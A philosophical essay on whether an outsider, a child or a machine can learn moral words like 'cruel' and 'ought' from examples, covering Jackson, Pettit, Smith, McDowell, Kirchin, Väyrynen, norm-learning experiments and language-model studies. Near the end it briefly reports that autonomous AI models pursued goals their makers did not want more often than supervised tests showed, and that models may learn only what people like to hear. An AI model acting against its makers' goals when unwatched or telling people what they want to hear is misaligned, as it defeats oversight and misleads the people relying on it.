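Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to McDowell's followers in "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000). Tsu explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (2012) that their argument starts from the fact that people have finite minds and learn words from a finite number of examples. After enough examples of a word's use, people can apply it to cases they have never come across. Jackson, Pettit and Smith think the best explanation is that the examples have something in common and the learner has grasped it.

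What they have in common may be complicated. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought that only a network of overlapping similarities unites all games. Suppose there are four games, and that

- the first and second share feature F₁,
- the second and third share feature F₂, and
- the third and fourth share feature F₃.

The four games may have no single feature in common, but each has F₁, F₂ or F₃. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count this as a pattern. It is more useful than a list of the four games, because a learner who has noticed it can apply it to a fifth. It is also much easier to learn than the endless phrase in Jackson's argument from supervenience.

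They also argue that words apply to things because of how those things are. If right acts were "a mess" when described in non-moral terms, it would be incredible that people apply "right" to them so consistently. We expect people to explain why they treat similar cases differently. For example, we ask defenders of abortion why they oppose infanticide, and we ask people who object to contraception as unnatural why they don't object to spectacles.

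This practice is good evidence that people expect a relevant difference between any two cases they judge differently. But a person could meet this expectation by citing a different kind of difference each time, with no single pattern common to all her answers. The argument from learning is more convincing, because it would be surprising if people could go on to new cases in the same way without having learned anything from the old ones.

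In a later, fuller account, Jackson and Pettit hold that learning moral words means mastering the three kinds of clause they use to define those words. Parents point to things that are good or wrong and to the features that make them so. They also teach their children how to reason with moral words and what kind of behaviour moral judgments call for.

Ellen would do better with this kind of teaching than with a list. When the villagers argue about the wedding speech, she can hear which facts they mention and which they ignore. She can learn that they never call an act cruel and kind in the same respect, and that they usually try to stop acts they think cruel. She can check her rule against each of these. However, Jackson and Pettit say that learners find out which reactions "are appropriate and are to be expected". Ellen can find out which reactions to expect by watching, but "appropriate"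 is a normative word that she would have to learn along with the others.

### Learning without a common feature

Tsu thinks people could learn moral words even if the acts they apply to have no common pattern. He mentions Jay Garfield's objection that people can learn a pattern only if it is fairly short and clear, and that nobody has produced a convincing one even for "game". Jackson, Pettit and Smith can answer that people often follow rules they can't state, as English speakers do with the order of adjectives. This is a good answer to Garfield's second point, but Jackson, Pettit and Smith would still have to explain how people learn the pattern if it is very complex.

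Tsu offers other explanations of how people apply a word to new cases. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one. This suggests that they learn what typical birds are like rather than a feature that all birds share. People may also learn generalisations that have exceptions. If you hear that Tweety is a bird, you infer that Tweety flies, but you withdraw the inference when you hear that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, Ellen could learn that causing distress is cruel unless something about the case makes it an exception.

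These explanations may well be correct, but they don't clearly support McDowell. Suppose a typical cruel act has three features: the victim suffers, the victim is helpless, and the person doing it enjoys it. Suppose also that an act is cruel if it has at least two of them. Now consider three acts:

- A man beats up someone his own size and enjoys it. (The victim suffers, and the man enjoys it.)
- A nurse who can't be bothered to get up leaves a baby crying with hunger. (The victim suffers and is helpless.)
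- A visitor amuses himself by mocking an unconscious patient, who never finds out. (The victim is helpless, and the visitor enjoys it.)

No feature is common to all three, but "has at least two of the three features" is a descriptive rule, and Ellen could learn it. The real rule would have to be far more complicated. McDowell's supporters could say that no such rule works, because a feature that makes one act cruel may make another act kind. They would have to show this separately, because evidence about robins and penguins doesn't establish it.

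Tsu's example of jade has the same weakness. People can apply a word consistently to quite different things, as they do with "jade", which covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures and chemical compositions. But a geologist with no interest in jewellery could learn to sort jade by testing for each mineral. Tsu replies that being either jadeite or nephrite is a trivial thing to have in common, like being either a theft or a killing. That may be a fair complaint about a moral principle, but a learner who only wants to sort the cases can use a trivial rule, as long as it is short enough to learn.

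He gets more help from McDowell's suggestion that our response to the acts may be what unites them. On this view, people can learn each other's words because they share a "form of life", which includes their interests, sense of humour and what they find outrageous. Tsu gives the example of an elderly Chinese man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. Chinese people would regard this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances and notice everything they have in common without any idea why they are pious.

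The foreigner could probably predict that people will call the next dance pious too, but he would have trouble with an act of piety that looked nothing like a dance. He could instead study the people who use the word. McNaughton and Rawling's *Descriptivism, Normativity and the Metaphysics of Reasons* quotes Jackson, who counts similarities as descriptive even if they depend on how acts are related to the people who use the moral words. "Tends to outrage people brought up in this village" is descriptive in this sense. Which acts the villagers will call cruel presumably depends on their brains and upbringing, so if Ellen knew enough psychology, she might be able to predict it without sharing their outrage.

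Ellen would then be predicting what the villagers say, including their mistakes. Suppose they have a painful initiation ceremony for children that is cruel, though they have never thought of it as cruel. She will correctly predict that they won't call it cruel, but if she concludes that it isn't cruel, she will be wrong. To apply the word correctly, she would have to know how the villagers would judge if they corrected their mistakes, which raises the same difficulties as describing an ideal observer.

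### What the examples can show

Kirchin is sympathetic to McDowell's conclusion, but he doesn't think examples like the chocolate can prove it. If there were only a finite number of ways for an act to be kind, even 20,005, an outsider could in principle list them all. So McDowell's supporters have to assume that there are infinitely many *ways* to be kind. Infinitely many kind acts wouldn't be enough, because they might all be kind in the same way, as acts of holding a door open for someone might be.

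The main evidence that there are infinitely many ways is that we can keep adding details that change our minds. For instance, if somebody has just hurt the little girl's feelings, it may be kinder to give her the chocolate in spite of her teeth. Kirchin thinks people who conclude from this that the changes could go on forever are already assuming that no descriptive rule will work. He says the same about the weaker claim that a rule will *probably* fail. People impressed by science, which has often found a simple pattern behind things that looked hopelessly varied, might think a rule will probably succeed.

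Kirchin himself claims only that moral words *could* be shapeless, and that we will never know for certain whether they are. Even if Ellen's rule has worked for the last thousand cases, it may fail on the next one, and she should worry about this. He contrasts her with ordinary speakers, who apply "kind" to new cases with confidence. He thinks it would be hard to see why their confidence was justified if they were relying on a descriptive pattern that they couldn't state and might not have fully grasped. He takes this as some support for the view that the pattern they follow is simply kindness, which doesn't divide into a description and an evaluation.

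This is not very persuasive, because people are just as confident about the order of adjectives. Kirchin recognises that his opponents can say this about "kind". He seems right about the more modest point that neither side has shown whether there is a descriptive pattern.

Väyrynen argues that if there were no pattern, "cruel" would be in the same position as many words that have nothing to do with value. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" without using the word or a near equivalent. "Painful" may also apply to things that have nothing in common except that they are painful. In biology, to take another of his examples, disabling a gene may make no difference to how a structure in an organism develops, because other genes do the same job, while removing a few cells may disrupt it completely. Structures of the same kind may therefore have no common pattern at the level of genes and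 molecules. If an outsider couldn't pick out cruel acts from descriptions that avoid the word "cruel", that may be for the same reason that nobody can pick out horses from descriptions that avoid the word "horse".

McDowell might welcome the comparison, since he thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire in training, and that no one could state the rule in terms that made sense from outside the practice. Väyrynen replies that most philosophers who appeal to shapelessness don't hold such a general view. Unless they accept it, they can't use shapelessness to draw special conclusions about morality. At most, he says, it shows that cruelty can't be reduced to something else, and the same would be true of many things that aren't evaluative.

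Children who have no word for horses learn one by seeing some horses, even though nobody can give them a definition. Ellen could perhaps learn "cruel" in the same way and gain a new concept. McDowell's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an outsider who tries to apply the word while thinking only in her old terms. Kirchin insists that the outsider in the argument mustn't imagine herself in the insiders' place, since she might then be becoming an insider. So the argument may show that Ellen can't learn the word and still have only descriptive concepts, but it doesn't show that she can't start with only those.

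Some of the difficulty may also come from words whose standards change with the context. People call redwoods and bumblebees old at very different ages, so a list of old things with their ages would be baffling to someone who didn't know what people were comparing them with. Väyrynen thinks "selfish" works similarly. Once the context has settled the standard, the word may have a clear descriptive pattern. Suppose that in some context a person counts as selfish if he prefers a certain amount of happiness for himself to at least ten more units of happiness for other people. Ellen could apply this standard without any view about whether selfishness is bad. But Väyrynen allows that people can disagree about which standard is appropriate. If someone says that ten units is too lenient, she may be making a moral criticism, and Ellen would need to understand it to know which standard to use.

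### Predicting a word without being guided by it

Suppose that Ellen succeeds. She can predict every use of "cruel" and can tell when the villagers misapply it. She also knows the inferences it supports, such as that a cruel act is usually wrong. She thinks of a joke about a shy neighbour and realises that telling it would be cruel. This matters to her only because people might be angry with her. If she were sure that nobody would find out who started the joke, she wouldn't count its cruelty as a reason against telling it. She has learned which things the word applies to and its role in reasoning, but not its use in guiding action.

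Hare would say that Ellen has only the descriptive part of the word's meaning. When she says "That joke is cruel," she is using the word as if it were in scare quotes, and isn't making the judgment that her neighbours make with the same words. But a non-cognitivist needn't say that she fails to understand her neighbours. An atheist can know what attitude a believer expresses by calling a film blasphemous without sharing that attitude. Likewise, if Ellen knows what attitude her neighbours express with "cruel", she understands their remarks, even though she can't sincerely make them herself.

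Bernard Williams, who accepted McDowell's argument, thought that to understand a word like "chaste", an anthropologist must at least "grasp imaginatively" its evaluative point, but need not live by it. On this view, Ellen may fail to understand "cruel" because she can't see why anyone would want to group those acts together, even though she can predict the word's use. Her indifference doesn't prevent her from understanding it. Kirchin similarly imagines an outsider who, by sheer luck, produces a complete and correct list of the ways to be kind. She couldn't explain why an item belongs on the list, or why one act is a better example of kindness than another. Kirchin counts the ability to explain these things as part of evaluative understanding, but adds that it would be unfair to demand it of an outsider when the question is only whether there is a descriptive pattern for her to find.

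Under Jackson and Pettit's theory, the answer depends on how strong the output clauses are. If believing that an act is wrong requires some inclination to avoid it, and Ellen has none, she doesn't believe that telling the joke is wrong, although she may know what it would be to believe it. If people only tend to act on such beliefs, Ellen could know this and be an exception herself, so she could understand "wrong" and believe that telling the joke is wrong.

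How Ellen makes her predictions also matters. Jackson and Pettit discuss someone who hears and believes that a boxer lost on a TKO, but has only a rough idea of what a TKO is. He thinks the boxer lost in whatever way people who know about boxing call a TKO. They deny that he gives the word the same meaning as the experts, because it would then be pointless for him to ask what a TKO is. If Ellen predicts the use of "cruel" only by studying the villagers' psychology, and by "cruel" she means "whatever they would call cruel", she isn't using the word with their meaning either.

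Väyrynen's view makes it easier to allow that someone with only descriptions could learn to apply a moral word, at least if it is a thick term. Understanding a word can't require knowing exactly what it applies to, since competent speakers sometimes disagree about that. He also thinks it is an open question whether thick terms are evaluative in meaning at all. Perhaps someone can coherently accept that an act is selfish or lustful but doubt that this makes it bad in any way. If the same is true of "cruel", Ellen's indifference to cruelty may be a defect in her character rather than in her understanding. This would be much harder to believe about "ought", which is used for little besides saying what to do.

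McNaughton and Rawling think that Ellen could be missing something even if the descriptive pattern were very simple. Suppose that a person has a reason to do something if and only if it would increase happiness. Ellen could then find all the reasons by finding out what would make people happy. But on their view, the descriptive fact that someone would enjoy a walk in the hills is distinct from the normative fact that this gives her a reason to go, however reliably the two occur together. So non-naturalism doesn't depend on McDowell's claim that the outsider would fail.

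A reductionist would reply that there is only one fact here, which Ellen knows and doesn't care about. Her behaviour can't settle who is right, since she would sort the cases equally well and tell the joke just as readily whichever view is true.

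## What children and machines learn about "ought" from examples

Ellen is imaginary, but psychologists have tested how children and adults learn rules from a few examples, and computer scientists have studied what machines can learn about obligation from people's behaviour and from text. Some of these learners are told which acts break a rule, while others only see what people do. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of writing that already contains "ought".

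### Examples of rule-breaking

Even when a teacher points to particular acts and says that they break a rule, the learner has to work out what the rule is. "Don't steal" forbids me to steal, but it doesn't require me to stop other people from stealing, and parents seldom explain this. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, cite research on family conversations in which parents rarely gave young children explicit moral rules, and mostly said "No!" or "Don't!" when they did. If a child's examples of violations are all of people stealing, they fit both a narrow rule against stealing and a wider rule against stealing or letting others steal.

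In 2016 Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used the "size principle" to explain why learners draw distinctions of this kind. Suppose there are eight ways for the vase in a classroom to break. In four of them a child knocks it over, and in the other four a child sees it wobble and doesn't catch it. A narrow rule against breaking the vase covers the first four cases, and a wide rule against breaking it or letting it break covers all eight. The teacher picks three violations at random, and in each one a child has knocked the vase over. The probability of her picking exactly those three examples is

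(1/4)³ = 1/64 if the school has the narrow rule

(1/8)³ = 1/512 if the school has the wide rule

So the examples are eight times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. A learner who first thought the two rules equally likely should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9, and each further example of the same kind doubles the odds in its favor. If letting the vase break were also against the rule, the teacher would probably have mentioned a case of it by now.

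May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates the principle with a friend who picks one of several dice, each with six to ten sides, and rolls it twelve times without telling you which one it is. Every roll is below 6. A ten-sided die could produce these rolls, but a six-sided one is about 460 times as likely to.

The experiments fit this account. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, participants saw examples in which someone's action caused a certain outcome, and then judged new cases. They extended the rule to other actions and other outcomes, but not to people who had failed to prevent an outcome.

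However, Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, report that participants drew this conclusion from a single example. One broken vase favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people have also learned that most rules forbid doing something but not allowing it to happen. If nine in ten of the rules a person knows are like this, she starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the narrow rule, and one example raises them to 18 to 1. An innate bias would give her the same starting odds, so we can't tell from the one-example result which explanation is right.

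May points out that many ordinary wrongs are omissions, such as forgotten birthdays, missed apologies and unpaid debts. Ann wrongs Bob by *not* doing something, so a learner who expects rules to forbid only actions might overlook her case. But the learner can easily correct this mistake if somebody labels one such omission a violation, because a rule that forbids only actions doesn't cover it.

Partington and colleagues tested a similar inference about who a rule applies to. They told 480 adults about two invented peoples, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who shared an island. In one version, 7 of the 20 Glerks and 28 of the 80 Hibbles wore ribbons. A video picked out four Glerks with ribbons and described each as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether other ribbon-wearers were breaking it too.

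A rule only for Glerks would have 7 violations on the island, and a rule for everyone would have 35. Under the size principle, four random examples favour the rule for Glerks by about (35/7)⁴, or 625 to 1. When the group in the video makes up 80 per cent of the population, the odds are only (35/28)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1.

People's answers changed in the direction this predicts. When the group in the video was a 20 per cent minority, participants applied the rule to a member of the other group 28 per cent of the time. This rose to 39 per cent when the groups were equal in size, and to 48 per cent when the group in the video was an 80 per cent majority. But 28 per cent is far higher than odds of 625 to 1 would predict. Partington and colleagues compared people's answers with a statistical model in which both kinds of rule started out equally likely, and concluded that people may be biased towards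 rules that apply to everyone. The participants may also have doubted that the examples were random. If the person who made the video had decided to film only Glerks, the examples would not be evidence about whether the rule applied to Hibbles.

The experimenters repeated the 20 and 80 per cent versions with 120 children. The 7- and 8-year-olds took account of the proportions, as the adults had, while the 5- and 6-year-olds tended to apply the rule to everybody in both versions.

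The participants in all these experiments were working out which cases a new rule covered. They didn't have to learn what breaking a rule is, because they already understood the experimenters' phrase "against the rule". They didn't have to care about ribbons either. The experiments also don't test McDowell's claim about outsiders, because the experimenters chose rules with an easy descriptive pattern.

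Nichols also tries to explain how children learn part of the role of moral words in reasoning. People treat stealing as wrong everywhere, but wearing pyjamas to school as wrong only in some places. May describes how a child in Australia might think July is a winter month everywhere, until she notices that people in films call it a summer month. She can explain the disagreement by supposing that each side is right about its own part of the world. On Nichols's account, children use disagreement about rules in the same way, and treat a rule as universal if nobody seems to dispute it. This may well be how people come to think some rules are universal, but it isn't a reliable way to find out which ones are, since everyone in a village could agree that employers may keep their servants' wages.

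### Regularities and reactions

Children also infer rules when nobody has pointed out a violation. In *So it is, so it shall be*, Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016) told children aged 4 to 13 and adults about two groups, Hibbles and Glerks, with different but harmless habits, then showed them individuals who did or didn't conform, such as a Hibble playing with the toys Glerks usually play with. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, the children thought it was bad not to behave like the rest of one's group. This tendency declined with age, and adults didn't share it. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes a version about music, in which children explained their disapproval with phrases like "that's not allowed".

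These children heard only what each group does, but they replied in normative words. To get from those descriptions to their answers, they had to assume that people should do what their group does. The study is good evidence that many children assume this, but not that the assumption is part of what "bad" or "not allowed" means. The adults understood the same words without making the same judgments, so the assumption looks more like an opinion that people outgrow.

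It also isn't clear that the children were making moral judgments. *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development* reports experiments with 747 children and adults in which children said it was wrong for an animal to behave in a way that was unusual for its kind. They may have thought the animal had a duty, or they may have used "wrong" without implying blame, as we do when we say a clock shows the wrong time.

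Tworek and Cimpian suggest how people get from what is typical to what ought to be. In five studies with 629 children and adults, they examined how people explain ordinary regularities. People tend to explain a custom by the inherent features of the things involved. For example, they might say that people give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, rather than because of the custom's history or florists' advertising. That explanation makes it easy to conclude that giving roses is good. But "beautiful" is at best a doubtful case of a descriptive word, so if this account is right, people's explanation of the custom already includes an evaluation, and they are not really reasoning from a bare regularity.

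Other experimenters watched what children do when somebody makes a mistake. In two studies, Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, had an adult show 2- and 3-year-olds how to play a simple game. After the children had played for a while, a puppet joined in and made a mistake. In the control conditions, the puppet made the same movements in a context where they weren't a mistake. These controls were useful because a child might object to a strange movement without having any idea of a rule.

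*Young children's creation and transmission of social norms* reports that 3-year-olds, and to some extent 2-year-olds, used normative language to protest against the puppet's mistakes. Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) describe the children's understanding as "agent-neutral", meaning that they apply the rules to other people as well as themselves. The children therefore not only sort moves into correct and incorrect ones but also use that knowledge to correct someone else, which is part of using a word like "ought" to guide action. They behave quite like Hart's villagers, who tell a man to take off his hat in church.

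*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules that define a game aren't social norms. Someone who moves a bishop sideways isn't playing chess, but he hasn't necessarily done anything he ought not to do. The children may only have meant that the puppet wasn't playing the game they had learned. On this view, children learn the norms of everyday life differently, as a practical skill that begins to develop in the first year through emotional engagement with other people. The objection limits what the games can show about moral words, although a child who only noticed that the puppet was playing a different game would have had little reason to protest.

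None of this shows whether a child would follow a rule against her own wishes. *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences* comes closer to testing this. On each trial, children aged about three and a half said which option they wanted to use, then heard somebody express either a norm or a preference. They were more willing to give up their own choice for a norm. It is harder to say why, because the statements of norms and preferences differed in several ways at once, as they do in ordinary speech. One of the speakers was a six-year-old girl, who may have seemed like an authority to a three-year-old. The experiment also didn't measure how strongly the children wanted their first choice, and a mild preference, such as for a blue cup over a red one, is easier to give up than a strong one.

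Even 2-year-olds have heard "no" and "don't" many times before they take part in such experiments. So the experiments can't show whether a child who had never encountered a normative word would come to think that some things are not allowed.

### Behaviour without labels

Children can learn something just from seeing what people choose, even when nobody tells them what those people want or which choices are wrong. Partington and colleagues describe a 2010 experiment in which someone took blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles and some blue flowers. Children aged 3 and 4 inferred that the person preferred blue flowers. If a fifth of the objects had been flowers, someone who took five at random would have got five flowers only about once in 3,000 tries.

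The statistics show that the person probably wasn't choosing at random, but not that she liked the flowers. To infer that she liked them, the children had to assume that people tend to take what they want. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone doesn't determine what a person prefers, so inferring preferences always requires some assumption of this kind.

We can see why from a single action. Ann repays Bob. Here are two explanations of what she did, with numbers for how much she values each option:

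| | Value of repaying | Value of keeping the money | How Ann chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible explanation | 1 | 0 | She takes the option she values most |
| Perverse explanation | 0 | 1 | She takes the option she values least |

Both explanations imply that Ann repays him. Watching her for longer won't show which is right, because they predict the same behaviour in every possible situation. The sensible explanation assigns values R to her options and says she chooses the highest, while the perverse one assigns −R and says she chooses the lowest, which is always the same option. A third explanation is that Ann values nothing and just acts as she does.

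Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a general preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the perverse one. It is almost as simple as the sensible explanation, since we get it by reversing both the values and the rule for choosing. Asking Ann what she wants wouldn't help either, unless we assume that she usually tells the truth.

In practice we can exclude the perverse Ann by assuming that people mostly try to get what they want. Ordinary mistakes are harder to interpret. If Ann pays late, she may care little about Bob, or she may be forgetful. A machine's conclusion will depend on what its designers assumed about how people make mistakes.

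This result is different from Hume's gap, because what Ann wants and the assumption that she usually acts on it are both descriptive. Even if we knew her preferences exactly, we would know only what she wants to do about the fifty pounds. The proof doesn't test any of the three ways of recovering "ought", but it matters to definitions that begin with what people want or value. For instance, a learner applying Lewis's definition of value couldn't find out what people desire to desire just by watching them.

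### Text that already contains moral words

Language models learn from text in which people use "ought", "must" and "wrong" throughout. The models are sometimes offered as evidence that a learner could acquire moral concepts from data alone, but they don't test whether a learner could do so from purely non-normative descriptions. They can show how much a learner may pick up from other people's use of normative words without growing up among those people.

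Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, tested whether models classify a sentence as expressing an obligation whenever it contains a word like "must". "You should have an umbrella when it rains" is reasonable advice, but nobody has a moral or legal obligation to carry an umbrella. The study gave the models 445 commonsense sentences that didn't express obligations, with and without "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". The table shows how many of the sentences each model classified as being about an obligation.

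| Model | Without such a word | With such a word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2% | 98% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 96% |
| Gemma-9B | 1% | 89% |
| Qwen-7B | 2% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 54% |

Park and colleagues write in their summary that models judge over 90 per cent of these sentences to be obligations, but in this comparison only the two versions of GPT-4o did. All the models are from an older generation, and newer ones may do better.

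People also react to these words, though less strongly. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), adding one raised people's average score for the commonsense sentences from 1.90 to 3.33, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90. For sentences that did involve duties, people gave an average score of 3.11 even without a word like "must", while GPT-4o gave 0.30. People could apparently recognise a duty from a description of the situation, as Ann's friend does when he hears about the loan, whereas GPT-4o seemed to need the word.

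But the wording of the test may explain some of this. In the main experiment, the researchers asked the models whether each *sentence* was "deontic" (concerned with obligation or permission). "You must carry an umbrella" is arguably deontic even though it is false. A model could classify it that way without treating the claim as true, just as an anthropologist can record what villagers think is wrong without agreeing with them. This would also explain why "must not" had much the same effect as "must", since a prohibition is deontic too. The researchers found a similar effect with other wordings, including whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", but these questions are still about what the sentence demands, not whether anyone has to comply.

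The reasons the models gave are better evidence of a mistake. When Park and colleagues asked for reasoning, the models sometimes justified calling something an obligation by pointing out that the word "must" was there. Giving them examples with reasons reduced the effect. The study suggests that these older models relied too much on wording when deciding what counts as an obligation, but it doesn't measure precisely how much.

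Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the role of such words in reasoning. They wrote 640 problems with one premise and another 480 with two, and asked models whether the conclusion followed. For example:

- It is obligatory to answer your question. Therefore, it is permitted to answer your question.
- It is not permitted to answer your question. Therefore, it is not obligatory to answer your question.

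Anyone who accepts that everything obligatory is permitted should also accept that whatever is not permitted is not obligatory. The models generally followed valid patterns, but even the best of them were often inconsistent about basic inferences like these. They also had trouble with negation, which affected them more than whether an argument was valid.

Some of the problems used made-up words, as in "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet." These are a good test of inference alone, because nobody can have an opinion about whether flibbertigibbeting is obligatory. The models did not handle all content equally well and, like people, were influenced by whether a conclusion agreed with common sense. Ozeki and colleagues also compared normative problems with similar ones about what is certain or possible. Psychologists generally think that people find the normative kind easier, but which kind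 was easier for the models depended on the task.

The right answer isn't always obvious, however. One example in the benchmark infers "You can choose to take care of your health" from "You must take care of your health." The benchmark classifies this as a valid step from obligation to permission. But "you can choose to" normally suggests that you may also choose not to, so a model that rejects the inference may understand English well. Ozeki and colleagues also include Ross's paradox to test whether models follow standard deontic logic or ordinary usage. A learner could reasonably follow either, but only ordinary usage reflects how most people reason with "must."

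### Whether choices can teach an "ought"

Companies also train language models on people's choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two of a model's answers and pick the one they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the one they picked. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that because of Hume's gap, no amount of such data can determine what ought to be chosen. The same recorded choice of answer A over answer B could come from a deep ethical commitment, a whim, going along with others, a misunderstanding of the question, or an attempt to influence the model.

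Most of the differences between these possibilities are psychological. We could ask her again next week to see whether it was a whim, or explain the question more clearly and see whether she changes her mind. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows that we would have to assume something about how her behaviour is related to her mind, but we make such assumptions about people all the time. So the example is mainly about how hard it is to discover what somebody thinks, which would be a problem even if there were no gap between "is" and "ought".

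Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" limits only what one can prove from descriptive premises, but children learn a word like "horse" from examples without proving anything. A machine might similarly use records of what people choose, criticise and call wrong to learn to sort new cases and draw inferences as people do. Spizzirri's argument doesn't show that the machine must fail, so we need experiments to find out whether it succeeds.

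Learning to use "ought" to guide action may be harder. Spizzirri cites 2025 work by Lynch and colleagues, who found that advanced models acting autonomously pursued goals their makers didn't want far more often than supervised tests had suggested. A model that gives correct answers about what it ought to do and then does something else may be like Ann, who knows that she ought to repay Bob but keeps the money. Or it may have learned only what people like to hear. Its answers alone wouldn't distinguish these cases, and on some views of moral judgment, its actions wouldn't either.

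Spizzirri's argument is much stronger if it is about justifying a standard. Suppose a company trains a machine on the choices of the villagers who see nothing wrong in withholding wages. The machine might learn perfectly which acts they approve of. But the conclusion that employers there may keep the wages also requires the premise that the villagers' approval makes an act permissible, or at least that they are reliable judges of what is permissible. More data about what they approve of won't establish that premise.

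Spizzirri anticipates the reply that designers can assume a normative framework and use data only to fill in the details. In an assistance game, for example, designers assume that a person has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much she values it, and the machine estimates those numbers from what she does. Spizzirri answers that this only moves the gap, because the assumption is itself a normative commitment. That isn't quite right, because whether a person's preferences can fit on a single scale is a descriptive question about her. (Spizzirri thinks they can't, because he accepts Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.) The normative assumption is that the machine *ought* to do whatever scores highest on that scale.

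People are in a similar position to the machine. Nichols argues that children learn moral rules largely from what adults call violations, and May objects that this isn't necessarily a good guide to ethics. He adds that people can go beyond what they were taught. American attitudes towards gay people changed within a few decades across many age groups, ethnic groups and religious denominations, so younger people replacing older ones can't be the main explanation. May thinks an important cause was that people already loved and respected relatives, friends and colleagues who later came out. They then found it hard to accept a daughter's relationship while condemning others just like it, and many resolved the inconsistency by accepting the others too.

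Spizzirri's remedy is to let a machine's values keep developing through its dealings with people, instead of fixing them in advance. This might help it notice when its old rules no longer suit new circumstances. But if records of human choices don't justify an "ought", adding more records later won't justify one either. May's parents did not change their minds just because they had more evidence of what other people approved of. They already had moral beliefs about how to treat their own children, and used them to criticise the rest of what they had learned. A machine that has picked up moral claims from text could perhaps do the same, but it would then be reasoning from moral premises and not from choices alone.
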